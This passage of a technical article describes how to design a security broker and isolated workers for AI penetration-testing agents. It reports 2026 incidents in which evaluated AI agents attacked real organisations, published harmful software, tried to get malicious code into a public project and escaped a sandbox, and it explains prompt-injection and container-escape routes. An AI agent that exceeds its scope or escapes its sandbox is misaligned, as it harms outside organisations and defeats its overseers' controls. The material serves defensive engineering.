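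Frequent amendments would weaken this safeguard, because people who see many approval requests begin to accept them without reading them. An owner who expects a penetration test to spread can authorise a longer list at the start and let the broker grant parts of it job by job. The owner then reads the list carefully once, before anyone is waiting for an answer.

### Scope failures in 2026

In July and August 2026, AI developers and a government institute reported that agents in security tests had acted against real organisations. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do, but they were set up much like an AI penetration test, with a model, security tools and a target.

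Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test environments of Anthropic's partner Irregular had an open internet connection, which neither company had noticed. Anthropic had intended to block all internet access, and its prompts told the models that they had none. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden data they had to retrieve.

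In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later found that the model had recognised the company as real but had assumed it was in scope because it was reachable and the name matched. In another run, Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

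Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. But a proxy around the worker alone might not have been enough, because the research model reached the internet through its permitted targets, which had their own internet connections. Such a proxy would have recorded only traffic to an approved address. A test range therefore needs the same filter around its targets. In a client's network, the owner has to control what the tested machines can reach.

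*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes Anthropic had made to its evaluation practice by 31 August. Evaluations now run without internet access by default, and evaluators must verify the isolation before each one. Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. The boundaries must be written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A description that turns out to be false gives the model no rule to follow. Evaluators must also confirm that each task is solvable and run a live monitor that has been given the scope and can end the exercise.

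Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, but later withdrew much of that judgment after finding that the models had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate all four.

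The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, had deliberately left internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it.

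AISI had granted internet access so that the agents could download tools. It expected them to leave real people alone but had not instructed them to, and no network control allowed downloads while blocking messages to strangers. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The test also had no dedicated live monitoring. The actions began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected them on 28 July, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding fine-grained network controls and live monitoring to these tests, and staff must justify internet access each time.

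In an incident disclosed earlier in July, OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that even a correct scope depends on the strength of the barrier that enforces it.

These figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because Anthropic and AISI had both switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests in order to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. AISI's 19 actions came mostly from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent failures. But customers are most likely to want the filters relaxed for security work, and Anthropic already gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without its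 cyber safeguards. A tool built on such a model has to rely on the broker and the proxy for protection.

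## The policy broker: issuing permission for one job

The owner's scope file covers the whole two-hour scan, but no single worker needs all of it. The policy broker divides it into smaller permissions, each for one job, and checks each time one is used.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a working prototype from April 2026, designed to keep secrets such as API keys and remote-login keys away from AI agents. The agent asks for an action, and the broker adds the secret and carries out the action itself. CapSeal handles web requests (HTTP) and commands over SSH, the protocol for remote login. It has no port scanner, but a scan could go through the same stages.

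### A request in six stages

1. Registration. The orchestrator connects to the broker and opens a session. The operating system tells the broker which process is at the other end of the connection, so a process can't simply claim to be another one.
2. Capability request. The orchestrator states what it wants to do and within what limits, such as a TCP port scan of eight named addresses.
3. Policy evaluation. The broker compares the request with its policy and grants it, refuses it or demands an extra confirmation. If it grants the request, it stores the capability and returns a handle, a reference that works only in this session.
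4. Invocation. When the orchestrator is ready to act, it sends the handle with the details of the call, a sequence number, a random value that it uses only once and the time.
5. Execution. The broker checks the call, adds any secret and performs the action. A port scan needs no secret, so here the broker would instead tell the egress proxy to let one worker's packets through to the eight addresses.
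6. Audit export. The broker produces a cryptographic proof that its record of the exchange belongs to a log to which entries can only be added.

Stages 2 and 4 are separate because approval can be slow and may involve a person, while each use has to be quick.

### The checks at each use

CapSeal's broker runs these checks every time the orchestrator uses a capability:

- Session: the call must come from the session that received the capability. A worker that copied the handle couldn't use it over its own connection.
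- Replay: the sequence number must be higher than the last one, the random value must be new and the timestamp must be recent. Otherwise, someone who recorded a valid call could send it again.
- Expiry: the capability must still be within its lifetime, and nobody may have revoked it.
- Quota: the call must not exceed the number of uses allowed.
- Scope: the arguments must fit the capability. A request to scan 192.0.2.10 would fail here even if it passed everything else.

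The scope check depends on the kind of action. For a web request, the broker checks the method, host and path, then the size and headers, and finally whether the body has the expected structure. It rejects any login header the agent supplies, adds the real key itself and removes credentials from the reply. Jin and colleagues contrast this with a general-purpose web proxy, which would add the key but still let the agent redirect or alter the request.

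For an SSH command, the capability names the host, the user, the start of the permitted command and the maximum number of arguments. The broker also compares the server's cryptographic key with one recorded in the capability. This check can detect a machine that has taken over a permitted address, which an address list can't, because that machine will have a different key. The paper's example gives this value only as "ssh-ed25519", a key type that many servers use. It may be an abbreviation, but a real capability has to contain the particular server's key.

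All of these checks happen when a call starts, so a scan that overruns still needs a timeout.

### A capability for eight hosts

Suppose the orchestrator splits the 40 hosts into five jobs of eight. The first covers 192.0.2.1 to 192.0.2.8. The next has to skip the excluded host, and its capability might look like this:

```yaml
capability_id: 5b1e8c40-7d2f-4a93-b6c1-90e2f4d7a318
job_id: port-scan-01-job-2
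scope_id: port-scan-01
scope_version: 1
issued_to: orchestrator-session-3
action: tcp_port_scan
targets:
  - 192.0.2.9
  - 192.0.2.11-192.0.2.17
ports: 1-1024
connection_attempts_per_second: 50
max_calls: 1
not_before: 2026-11-03T20:10:00Z
expires: 2026-11-03T20:20:00Z
```

The capability lasts 600 seconds. Trying 1,024 ports on eight hosts takes 8,192 connection attempts, or 164 seconds at 50 per second, which leaves time for retries.

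The owner allowed 50 attempts per second for the whole scan, so the broker can issue the five capabilities one after another and let each job use the full rate. The whole scan still takes about 14 minutes. If all five jobs ran at once at the full rate, they would send five times the allowed number of attempts per second. If they each ran at a fifth of the rate, each job would take 819 seconds and outlast its capability.

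Anyone could edit a text file like this one, so the text alone isn't a capability. The broker can keep the record and give out only a handle, as CapSeal does, or it can sign the record cryptographically so that other components can detect changes without asking the broker.

The broker shouldn't take the contents from the model's request alone. In the Agent Access Model, which Cloudflare published in August 2026, Silverlock starts from a task template, a description of what one kind of task may do. A person writes it once, and every later run uses it, so the number of policies grows with the kinds of task and not with the number of runs. When a task starts, the system keeps only what the template, the rights of the person who asked and the resource owner's policy all allow:

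authority = template ∩ requester's rights ∩ owner's policy

(Silverlock also includes the rights of the agent service itself, which can only reduce the result further.) The request can be for less than this, but not more. For the second job, the result might be as follows.

| Limit | Task template | Requester's rights | Owner's policy | This job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Up to 8 hosts | 192.0.2.0/24 | The 40 listed hosts | The 8 requested hosts |
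| Actions | TCP port scan | TCP port scan, reading server settings | TCP port scan | TCP port scan |
| Ports | All | All | 1-1024 | 1-1024 |
| Attempts per second | 100 | No limit | 50 | 50 |
| Time | 600 seconds | Until 23:00 | 20:00 to 22:00 | 600 seconds, ending by 22:00 |

The analyst who started the scan is allowed to read server settings in other work, but this worker is not, because neither the template nor the owner's policy includes that right. If the job started at 21:55, the capability would last five minutes instead of ten.

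A request may also fall partly outside the permitted set. If the model submits a request for 192.0.2.9 through 192.0.2.17 and 192.0.2.10 is not permitted, the broker could drop that host and grant the rest, or refuse the whole request. Dropping the host saves a step, but the final report might then wrongly list it as scanned. Refusal is safer for a scan, since the model can resubmit the request with a correct list.

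### Permissions that can only shrink

Silverlock also describes a mechanism, the Trust Ratchet, that can narrow an agent's permissions during a task. An agent that can send data out becomes more dangerous once it has read confidential data. The policy therefore lists events in advance, such as reading a protected record, and the permissions that each event removes.

His example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. It fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It may also open a support case with the processor. The processor's report is protected, so the system withholds it from the model while removing the agent's access to the processor and the support desk. Every component that enforces the rules must confirm the change before the model receives the report. If one doesn't respond, the model never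 receives it.

The agent then reads a ledger entry in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so but fails, because the narrower permission, unlike the original, doesn't include support cases.

Once the system has removed a permission, neither renewing a credential nor getting human approval during the task can restore it. For the port scan, R. Menon, who owns the network, could lower the rate immediately if the scan began to overload a server, but raising it again would require a new job.

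Silverlock acknowledges that a coarse policy will block legitimate work too. Penetration testing would probably be disrupted most again, since a rule that cut off the network after the first captured password would end many tests early. He also leaves open how one agent should serve several people with different rights. A security team that shares a tool can avoid this problem by starting a separate job for each analyst. Silverlock presents the whole model as a proposal and gives no test results for it.

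### Handing over a token or acting for the worker

CapSeal's broker uses the secret on the agent's behalf. A broker can instead give the worker a token, a string of data that a service accepts as proof of permission, and let the worker contact the service directly. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes both designs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the internet standards body. It has no official standing and was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

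When the broker makes calls on the worker's behalf, the worker never holds a credential that an attacker could steal by taking it over. The broker can inspect each request and reply, and the service doesn't need to support temporary tokens. But every call makes an extra hop, the broker has to parse every service's format, and all work stops if the broker fails.

The broker can issue a short-lived token once, and the worker then calls the service directly at full speed. The large cloud providers already issue such tokens. However, the worker holds a real credential until the token expires, and how narrow its permissions are depends on the service. If a service offers only "read everything" and "write everything", the broker can't issue anything narrower.

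Hartman recommends tokens as the main method and keeps the proxy for services that don't support them. He discourages having the broker hand over the long-lived credential and cancel it afterwards, because the credential stays live if the cancellation fails. Jin and colleagues prefer to have the broker act. Sweeney (2026) also keeps the underlying tokens hidden from agents in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, a draft from July. The disagreement is largely about whether an attacker may already control the worker. Pasquini and colleagues recommend assuming that an attacker does control a security tool's worker, which favours having the broker act wherever the credential is powerful.

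In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes a cloud-management agent that needs to read performance data, query a database, open a ticket and notify the staff on call. Normally it would hold four sets of long-lived credentials. With a broker, it holds one read-only token for the performance data, valid for 60 seconds. Hartman argues that an attacker who takes over the agent at that moment can't move on to the database because the credential for it doesn't exist yet.

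However, the attacker could ask for one, because the agent's identity is genuine and the broker approves low-risk requests automatically. Hartman's list of threats includes a compromised agent that words its requests to qualify for automatic approval. Only the policy for the task limits what a captured agent can obtain, since a short lifetime only limits what a thief can do with a copied token.

Neither design suits a port scan well. A token would have no effect because the machines being scanned don't check for one. Running nmap in the broker would be worse, because the broker holds the organisation's secrets and would have to process replies from possibly hostile machines. A better option is to leave the scanner in the worker and have the broker send the capability's limits to the egress proxy. Having the broker act directly suits short operations that need a secret, such as logging in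 to a server to install a fix.

### What the token standards leave unprotected

Most developers who choose tokens would start from OAuth 2.0, the usual framework for giving an application limited access to an online account. The mechanisms below only carry a decision the broker has already made about whether a job should go ahead.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to trade one token for another. The orchestrator sends a token that represents the analyst and can add one that represents itself. It also names the service and the permissions it needs. The server replies with a new token, which can be narrower and can expire sooner. In the standard's first example, the new token lasts one minute.

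How narrow the new token is depends entirely on the policy of the server that issues it, because Jones and colleagues leave token security out of the standard. A token requested for several permissions at several servers also grants every permission at every server. Suppose a remediation job has to read the settings of a web server and restart a database server. If the orchestrator requests both permissions at both servers together, the token will also let the job restart the web server. Requesting a separate token for each server avoids this.

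Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one leaves the broad one valid, so an orchestrator that passes the narrow token to a worker must keep the broad one where the worker can't reach it. Cancelling the broad token doesn't automatically cancel the narrow one. The server also has to verify who is requesting the exchange, or anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

A token can list everyone who passed the authority along, from the analyst to the current holder. Jones and colleagues allow services to consider only the current holder when they decide on access, and treat the earlier names as information. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent such delegation. A mailing-list write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, claims that an attacker with two genuine tokens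 could combine their histories into one that never happened, unless each step has its own signature. So the list may not be reliable evidence of who was responsible for an incident.

An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, prevents this by tying the token to a cryptographic key pair. The client keeps the private key and uses it to sign a fresh proof for each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof. Each proof includes the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the token.

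The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. If the orchestrator sends the list of addresses to the broker in the body, the same proof is valid whether the list contains 192.0.2.9 or 192.0.2.10. Encryption normally prevents changes in transit, but software that decrypts the request before the broker sees it could alter the list. Silverlock's solution is to freeze the complete request, including all of its arguments, before checking it, and then to execute exactly that version.

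Proof of possession also gives little protection if the attacker is inside the program that holds the key. Fett and colleagues warn that such an attacker can sign new proofs for as long as the program is online, even if the key can't be copied. The attacker can also sign proofs with future dates and take them away, unless the server requires each proof to contain an unpredictable value that it has recently issued. The key should therefore be kept outside any worker that may be hostile. Silverlock keeps it in the software that handles the model's calls, out of the model's reach. In Hartman's draft, the agent creates the key pair itself, and he concedes that someone who steals both the key and the token defeats the protection.

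Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, take a different approach, in which whoever holds a credential can narrow it without contacting the broker. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a chain of codes computed with HMAC. HMAC combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key. Each code in the chain serves as the key for the next:

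```text
s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "targets: the 40 listed hosts")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "targets: 192.0.2.9, 192.0.2.11-192.0.2.17")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "expires: 2026-11-03T20:20:00Z")
```

K is the broker's secret key. The broker gives the orchestrator the identifier, the first caveat and s1. The orchestrator adds the other two caveats, computes s3 and passes the result to the worker without s1 or s2. The worker could add another caveat by using s3 as a key, but it can't remove the expiry time because that would require s2, which it can't work out from s3. To check the macaroon, the broker recomputes the chain from K and tests every caveat.

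This enforces Silverlock's rule that permissions only shrink, without extra traffic to the broker. But a macaroon is still a bearer credential (López-Alt, 2013, *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*), so a thief can use it within its caveats. With the construction shown here, any component that checks macaroons needs K, which also lets it create them, so an egress proxy that held K could issue permissions as well as enforce them. The broker also has no record of caveats that others add, unless they report them. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

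### What CapSeal's tests found

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent the secret directly. For each protocol, they ran a legitimate task, a prompt designed to make the agent reveal its key, and a prompt designed to make it use the key for something unauthorised.

| Measure | Baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent revealed the HTTP key | 100% | 0% |
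| Agent revealed the SSH key | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use, HTTP and SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, HTTP and SSH | 100% | 100% |

CapSeal did better only in the first row. The benefit is real but unsurprising, since an agent that never receives a key can't reveal it. The test mainly confirms that the prototype doesn't leak the key by some other route, such as an error message.

Unauthorised use matters more for scope, but the tests show no benefit from the broker on this measure, because the baseline agents didn't misuse their keys either. The prompts may have been too weak. Given the number of trials, the true rate of unauthorised use in each system could be as high as 3.7%. To test whether the broker prevents such use, a repeat would need prompts that make agents that hold the key misuse it.

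In the median case, CapSeal added 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. This nearly doubled the time for the web request, but the total was still well under a millisecond. These figures come from 500 measurements per protocol against targets on the local machine, and the SSH figure excludes connection setup. A broker elsewhere on the network would add more delay. A scan needs the broker's approval only once every few minutes, though, so the delay is still no reason to do without one.

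Jin and colleagues also report that CapSeal was faster than two rival designs, which they rebuilt from public descriptions. For the slowest 5% of SSH commands, however, CapSeal was slightly slower than both.

Little other evidence exists. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers related to AI agent security, 37 of them preprints. It found that researchers had studied attacks in some depth but paid much less attention to controls on deployed systems and to ways of withdrawing a capability.

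### The broker as a target

A broker takes power away from the model and the workers by collecting it in one place, so critics can reasonably object that it only moves the problem. In March 2026, attackers added malicious code to published versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for dozens of AI services. The code stole passwords and keys from machines that ran it, and Hartman cites an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities. He presents the attack as a reason to use a broker, since LiteLLM kept long-lived keys where the attackers could read them, but the vault behind a broker also holds long-lived keys.

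His main defence is to split the broker in two. One part reads untrusted requests and decides whether to approve them. The other issues credentials, but only for approvals that the first part has signed. The first part therefore holds no secrets for an attacker to steal, much as the unprivileged half of OpenSSH handles untrusted data without the server's key.

The split doesn't protect as much as Hartman claims. An attacker who controls the deciding part can't read the vault, but can sign an approval for any agent, and the issuing part will then issue the token. Hartman rates a takeover of the issuing part, where the attacker needs no approval, as the most severe threat in his design. He accepts that the real credential has to be in that part's memory briefly each time it creates a token. CapSeal instead uses a single component that grants, enforces and records. Jin and colleagues present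 this as a strength because nothing can reach a secret by another path, but it also means the checks at invocation aren't independent of one another if someone takes over the broker.

The broker can also become a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, without anyone taking it over. Suppose one broker serves two clients, and the model working for the first asks to scan a machine that belongs to the second. If the broker checks only whether some owner has authorised that address, it will approve the scan. In February 2024, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, who teach security at the SANS Institute, reported a similar flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a commercial security product with access to all of its customers' cloud accounts. Under certain conditions, it could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

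To prevent this, the broker has to identify each caller and use only the permissions that belong to that caller's job. CapSeal gets the caller's identity from the operating system, and Hartman's draft uses short-lived certificates that each agent must requalify for. With a shared internal key like RedAmon's, the broker couldn't tell callers apart. The broker also has to check the destination immediately before it uses a secret, including after a redirect. Hartman's draft adds that the broker must ignore the model's stated reason when deciding on a request, because an attacker may have shaped the wording. The broker keeps the reason only for later investigation.

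If an attacker controls the orchestrator, identifying the caller doesn't help, because the requests really do come from the orchestrator. The attacker can request any scan the owner has authorised, but still can't get a capability for an unauthorised address such as 192.0.2.10.

A broker is a single point of failure, which forces a choice between security and availability. Silverlock, Hartman, and Jin and colleagues all choose to fail closed. In Hartman's draft, the system issues no new credentials if the policy component, the vault or the audit log is down. If only the approval service is down, the system still handles low-risk requests but refuses the rest. An outage delays a port scan's report, but if it stops a remediation tool in the middle of an attack, a server could stay vulnerable for hours.

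Hartman expects that staff under such pressure will build unofficial ways around the broker. He therefore includes an official bypass, which needs two people, expires after 30 minutes by default and leads to a mandatory review. The network must also block direct routes to the services behind the broker, or a compromised agent could bypass the broker.

Hartman argues that the same design works for one person running every component on a single laptop. The separation is then much weaker. CapSeal's guarantees explicitly assume that no attacker has administrator rights on the broker's machine, yet the audit by Pasquini and colleagues showed how often an attacker can get from the worker to the operator's machine. A broker on that machine might be compromised too. The broker should run on a separate machine, or at least under an account that no worker can reach.

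## Building workers that hold few privileges and no secrets

Pasquini and colleagues base their proposed architecture on their rule that designers should assume the worker is hostile. They treat everything inside the worker as public and try to limit what an attacker who can run any program there could reach next.

Because the worker is disposable and holds nothing of value, they see little benefit in blocking particular shell commands or protecting the worker's own files. They also have little objection to its tools running as administrator, unless the container has some other dangerous access, such as the Docker socket.

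The architecture is a proposal, and Pasquini and colleagues report no attempt to build or test it. The evidence for it is their audit, in which they broke into several tools by routes that its rules would have closed. This is decent evidence for the individual rules, but it doesn't show that attackers would have no other way into a finished system, or how much the extra parts would slow a penetration test.

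### Separating the worker from the orchestrator

The orchestrator needs the model's API keys and the records of past jobs, so an attacker who controls the worker will try to reach the orchestrator next. Pasquini and colleagues separate the two at four levels: operating system, network, files and application messages.

PentestGPT runs the orchestrator and the worker in one container, so whoever controls the worker controls both. The proposed design gives each its own container. Pasquini and colleagues would also accept an orchestrator that runs directly on the operator's machine, but that makes the network separation essential, and there is no second barrier if an attacker gets past it.

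Network separation puts the two on different networks, with only the necessary ports open between them. RedAmon lacks this separation. Its worker shares a network with a service that prepares scans and accepts requests without a password. An attacker in the worker can tell this service to fetch its settings from a web server running in the same worker. The settings name a container image of the attacker's choice, and the service starts it with access to the network of the operator's machine. If the worker had no route to the service, the attack would fail at the first request.

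The worker and the orchestrator should also share no folders. PentestGPT keeps the settings for Claude Code, the coding agent it runs on, in a folder that the worker can write to. Claude Code runs any commands listed in those settings as "hooks" before the first tool call of each session, so an attacker who adds a command there regains control every session. Shared folders also endanger the human operator, who might run a malicious script that an attacker left among the test results.

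At the application-message level, the orchestrator should run as few tools as possible itself, because the model choosing their arguments may have been manipulated. Pasquini and colleagues describe a function that saves a report under a name the model supplies. If the name is `../.bashrc` and the function doesn't check it, the report could overwrite a file of commands that a shell runs at startup. The orchestrator's user interface also needs a login secret that never enters the worker, or an attacker could pose as the operator.

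### Handling what the worker sends back

The worker still needs some communication, so Pasquini and colleagues allow two channels, one for commands and their output and one for artefacts, the files that the worker produces.

Command output can contain anything an attacker likes, including characters that have a special meaning to the next program. If the orchestrator pastes a file name from the output into a shell command or a database query, part of that name may run as code. The orchestrator should parse the output into the fields it expects, discard the rest and never build a command by joining pieces of text.

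Well-funded products have this kind of flaw too. Rashidi reports that an entrant at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, won $40,000 by exploiting a single bug in how OpenAI's Codex coding agent neutralised its input.

The output also goes into the text that the model reads. The separation in STRIX is weak because it marks the start and end of a tool's output with tags in ordinary text. An attacker can include the closing tag in the output and then write as if they were the operator. The structured tool-call formats that model providers offer avoid this trick, but they don't stop the model from believing a false statement in the output.

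To transfer artefacts such as screenshots, the model calls a function like `upload_artifacts_from_worker(path)`, which copies a file into an isolated folder on the orchestrator's side. Because files have only one route, the designer can add a malware check or a human approval in one place. Both matter most for code that the system might later run itself, such as a new plugin. The 40-host scan produces only a list of ports, which fits in the command channel, so its workers don't need an artefact channel.

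### Ordinary and privileged workers

Only the few tools that need a special operating-system privilege go into privileged workers. The rest run in an ordinary worker, where the model may enter any command.

Even an ordinary worker may start with a privilege it doesn't need. Docker's standard settings let containers send raw packets, although Pasquini and colleagues write that containers can't do this by default. Tenable's *CIS Docker v1.3.1 L1 Docker Linux.audit*, a file for checking a machine against a common security benchmark, and Red Hat both list the raw-packet privilege (NET_RAW) among Docker's defaults. Tenable's file recommends removing NET_RAW unless the container needs it, because an attacker could use it to send forged traffic. Some of the tools that the audit lists as not adding this privilege may therefore have had it anyway.

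The operator has to remove it explicitly:

```bash
# ordinary worker
docker run --rm --cap-drop=ALL --network=worker-net worker-image

# port-scan worker
docker run --rm --cap-drop=ALL --cap-add=NET_RAW --network=scan-net scan-image
```

Both commands drop every Linux capability, and the second adds one back. According to Red Hat, a process inside the container can't regain a capability that Docker dropped before the container started. This has little effect on ordinary tools. Datadog Security Labs found that even ping, the usual reason for granting the raw-packet capability, works without it in recent versions of Docker.

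None of the escapes in the audit depended on raw packets, but NET_RAW, the privilege that allows a program to send them, has been dangerous before. gVisor (2020) describes a flaw in how the Linux kernel handled raw packets, which a program in a default Docker container might have used to escape. An ordinary worker without NET_RAW couldn't have reached the faulty code.

### The port scan as a typed function

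A basic TCP scan can do without the privilege. nmap can open an ordinary connection to each port, which any program is free to do. With raw packets, it can send only the packet that opens a connection and abandon the exchange after the reply, and it can identify a target's operating system. If R. Menon wants only a list of open ports, the ordinary method is enough and the safest choice. Where the raw method is worth having, the function that the privileged worker offers could look like this in Python:

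```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class PortResult:
    address: IPv4Address
    port: int
    is_open: bool

def tcp_port_scan(
    signed_capability: bytes,   # added by the orchestrator, not the model
    targets: list[IPv4Address],
    first_port: int,
    last_port: int,
    packets_per_second: int,
) -> list[PortResult]:
    cap = verify_signature(signed_capability, BROKER_PUBLIC_KEY)

    require(cap.action == "tcp_port_scan")
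    require(cap.not_before <= now() < cap.expires)
    require(1 <= len(targets) <= 8)
    require(len(set(targets)) == len(targets))
    require(all(address in cap.targets for address in targets))
    require(cap.first_port <= first_port <= last_port <= cap.last_port)
    require(1 <= packets_per_second <= cap.attempts_per_second)

    command = [
        "/usr/bin/nmap", "-sS", "-Pn", "-n",
        "-p", f"{first_port}-{last_port}",
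        "--max-rate", str(packets_per_second),
        "-oX", "-",
        *[str(address) for address in targets],
    ]
    xml = run_without_shell(command)
    return keep_only_ports(xml, targets, first_port, last_port)
```

Each `require` line ends the call if its condition is false. Python doesn't enforce the declared types when a program runs, so the code that receives the request also has to convert each value and reject any that don't fit.

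The model chooses the addresses, the ports and the speed, and the function fixes everything else. The option `-sS` selects the raw-packet method. `-Pn` skips nmap's usual check for live machines, because that check would send packet types the owner hasn't authorised, and `-n` turns off name lookups.

Because every target must be a valid IPv4 address, the model can't pass an nmap option as a target. Pasquini and colleagues single out `--script`, which makes nmap run scripts and would let an attacker execute arbitrary code in the privileged worker. A general "extra options" argument would reintroduce that risk. Testers who also need to identify operating systems should get a second function with its own rules.

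The broker has already checked the addresses against the scope, and this function repeats the check without needing a secret. The worker holds only the broker's public key, which lets it verify signatures but not create them.

The function returns only addresses, port numbers and true-or-false values, so it can't pass on a banner that contains instructions. A target could still send a malformed packet that exploits a bug in nmap, and the attacker would then control what the worker returns. The orchestrator should check the results against the same types and discard any address or port it didn't ask about. It can't tell whether a port reported as closed is really open.

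An attacker inside this worker would also have the raw-packet privilege and could put a false sender address on packets. The egress proxy should drop any packet that doesn't have the worker's own address as its sender. These packets may bypass a filter inside the worker. According to gVisor's *package packet*, for example, packets that a program writes directly to gVisor's network layer skip the firewall's input and output rules.

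### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A flaw in the kernel that containers share, or in the software that starts them, can let an attacker escape even if the operator has configured everything correctly. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw, since patched, in runc, the program that starts containers for many agent sandboxes. It leaked a reference to a folder on the host machine, which let a malicious container reach the host's files. Models can also look for such openings themselves. In SandboxEscapeBench, a test in Rashidi's review, capable models found and exploited known kinds of weakness planted in containers.

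gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel between the worker and the real one. This second kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the worker's requests, so the worker never deals with the real kernel directly. It would have stopped the raw-packet escape of 2020, because it supports raw packets but leaves out the feature that contained the flaw.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation features separate it from the rest of the machine, so an attacker would have to break the virtualisation to get out. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for agents' sandboxes, but not as a mandatory control.

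The extra protection makes workers somewhat slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection and has an overhead of about 20% to 40% for sequential file reads. The paper considers neither a problem, because the model takes far longer to respond. At 50 attempts per second, the port scan has 20 milliseconds for each attempt, so a delay of 5 milliseconds would fit.

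*Airlock* (2026) reports that using virtual machines increased the average local tool call from 1.04 seconds to 1.28. Network-heavy tasks had the largest increase, 39%, while disk-heavy tasks didn't slow down. A complete task took only 7% longer, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, because calls to the model took up most of the time.

Start-up time matters mainly for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) targets a start-up time of under 10 milliseconds, on the grounds that a container or microVM is excessive for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Each eight-host job in the port scan sends packets for at least 164 seconds, so even a start-up time of several seconds would add little to the job's length.

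Much of the start-up delay comes from loading software and data into the worker. Earlier research reviewed in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) found that containers start faster than virtual machines and that the kernel's isolation features add very little delay. *Readie* (2026) attributes long starts to the libraries and data that a sandbox has to load, and avoids some of this loading by copying workers from snapshots that already have the libraries and data in memory. A scanning worker needs little more than nmap, which helps it start quickly and leaves an attacker fewer programs to use.

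| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the operator's machine | The kernel | The kernel, behind gVisor's own | The hardware and the virtualisation software |
| Start-up | Fastest of the older comparisons | Container start plus gVisor's kernel | Slower without a snapshot |
| Measured slowdown | Near zero in most older tests | 2–5 ms per TCP connection (*Caging the Agents*) | 23% per local tool call (*Airlock*) |
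| Raw packets | With NET_RAW | With NET_RAW and a gVisor setting | Through the microVM's own kernel, if the product's network passes them |

The figures come from different systems and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the technologies. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Products of the same general kind also differ in what they support. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests on five sandboxes for coding agents; two passed 19 and the other three passed 12. Because of these differences, finding out whether a sandbox supports nmap requires running nmap in it.

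In gVisor, a program needs both NET_RAW and the option `--net-raw=true` to send packets directly to the network layer, according to Krakauer's *AF_PACKET support for netstack (aka epsocket)* (2019). gVisor can also use the host's network stack for speed, but gVisor's *Networking* warns that this weakens the isolation, so a scanning worker should leave host networking off.

An experimental gVisor option would suit the egress proxy. It hands every packet from the worker's main network connection to an outside program, which can filter it, and the worker won't start if that program isn't running. Any second connection bypasses the filter, so the worker should have only one. gVisor can also limit outgoing traffic, but it limits bytes per second, while the owner's limit is on connection attempts.

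The case for a microVM is stronger for an ordinary worker, because the attacker can run anything in it. gVisor may be enough for a port-scan worker, which runs one fixed program. A plain container is the weakest choice for either, but one without extra privileges would still have prevented most of the damage in the audit.

### Starting and discarding a worker

Each of the five jobs in the scan runs in its own worker, which starts from the same clean image. The orchestrator deletes the worker and its disk when the job ends, so an attacker who took over the worker for 192.0.2.1 to 192.0.2.8 loses it before the scan of 192.0.2.9 begins. Old sandboxes also gradually fill up with code and secrets, which NVIDIA gives as a reason to delete them.

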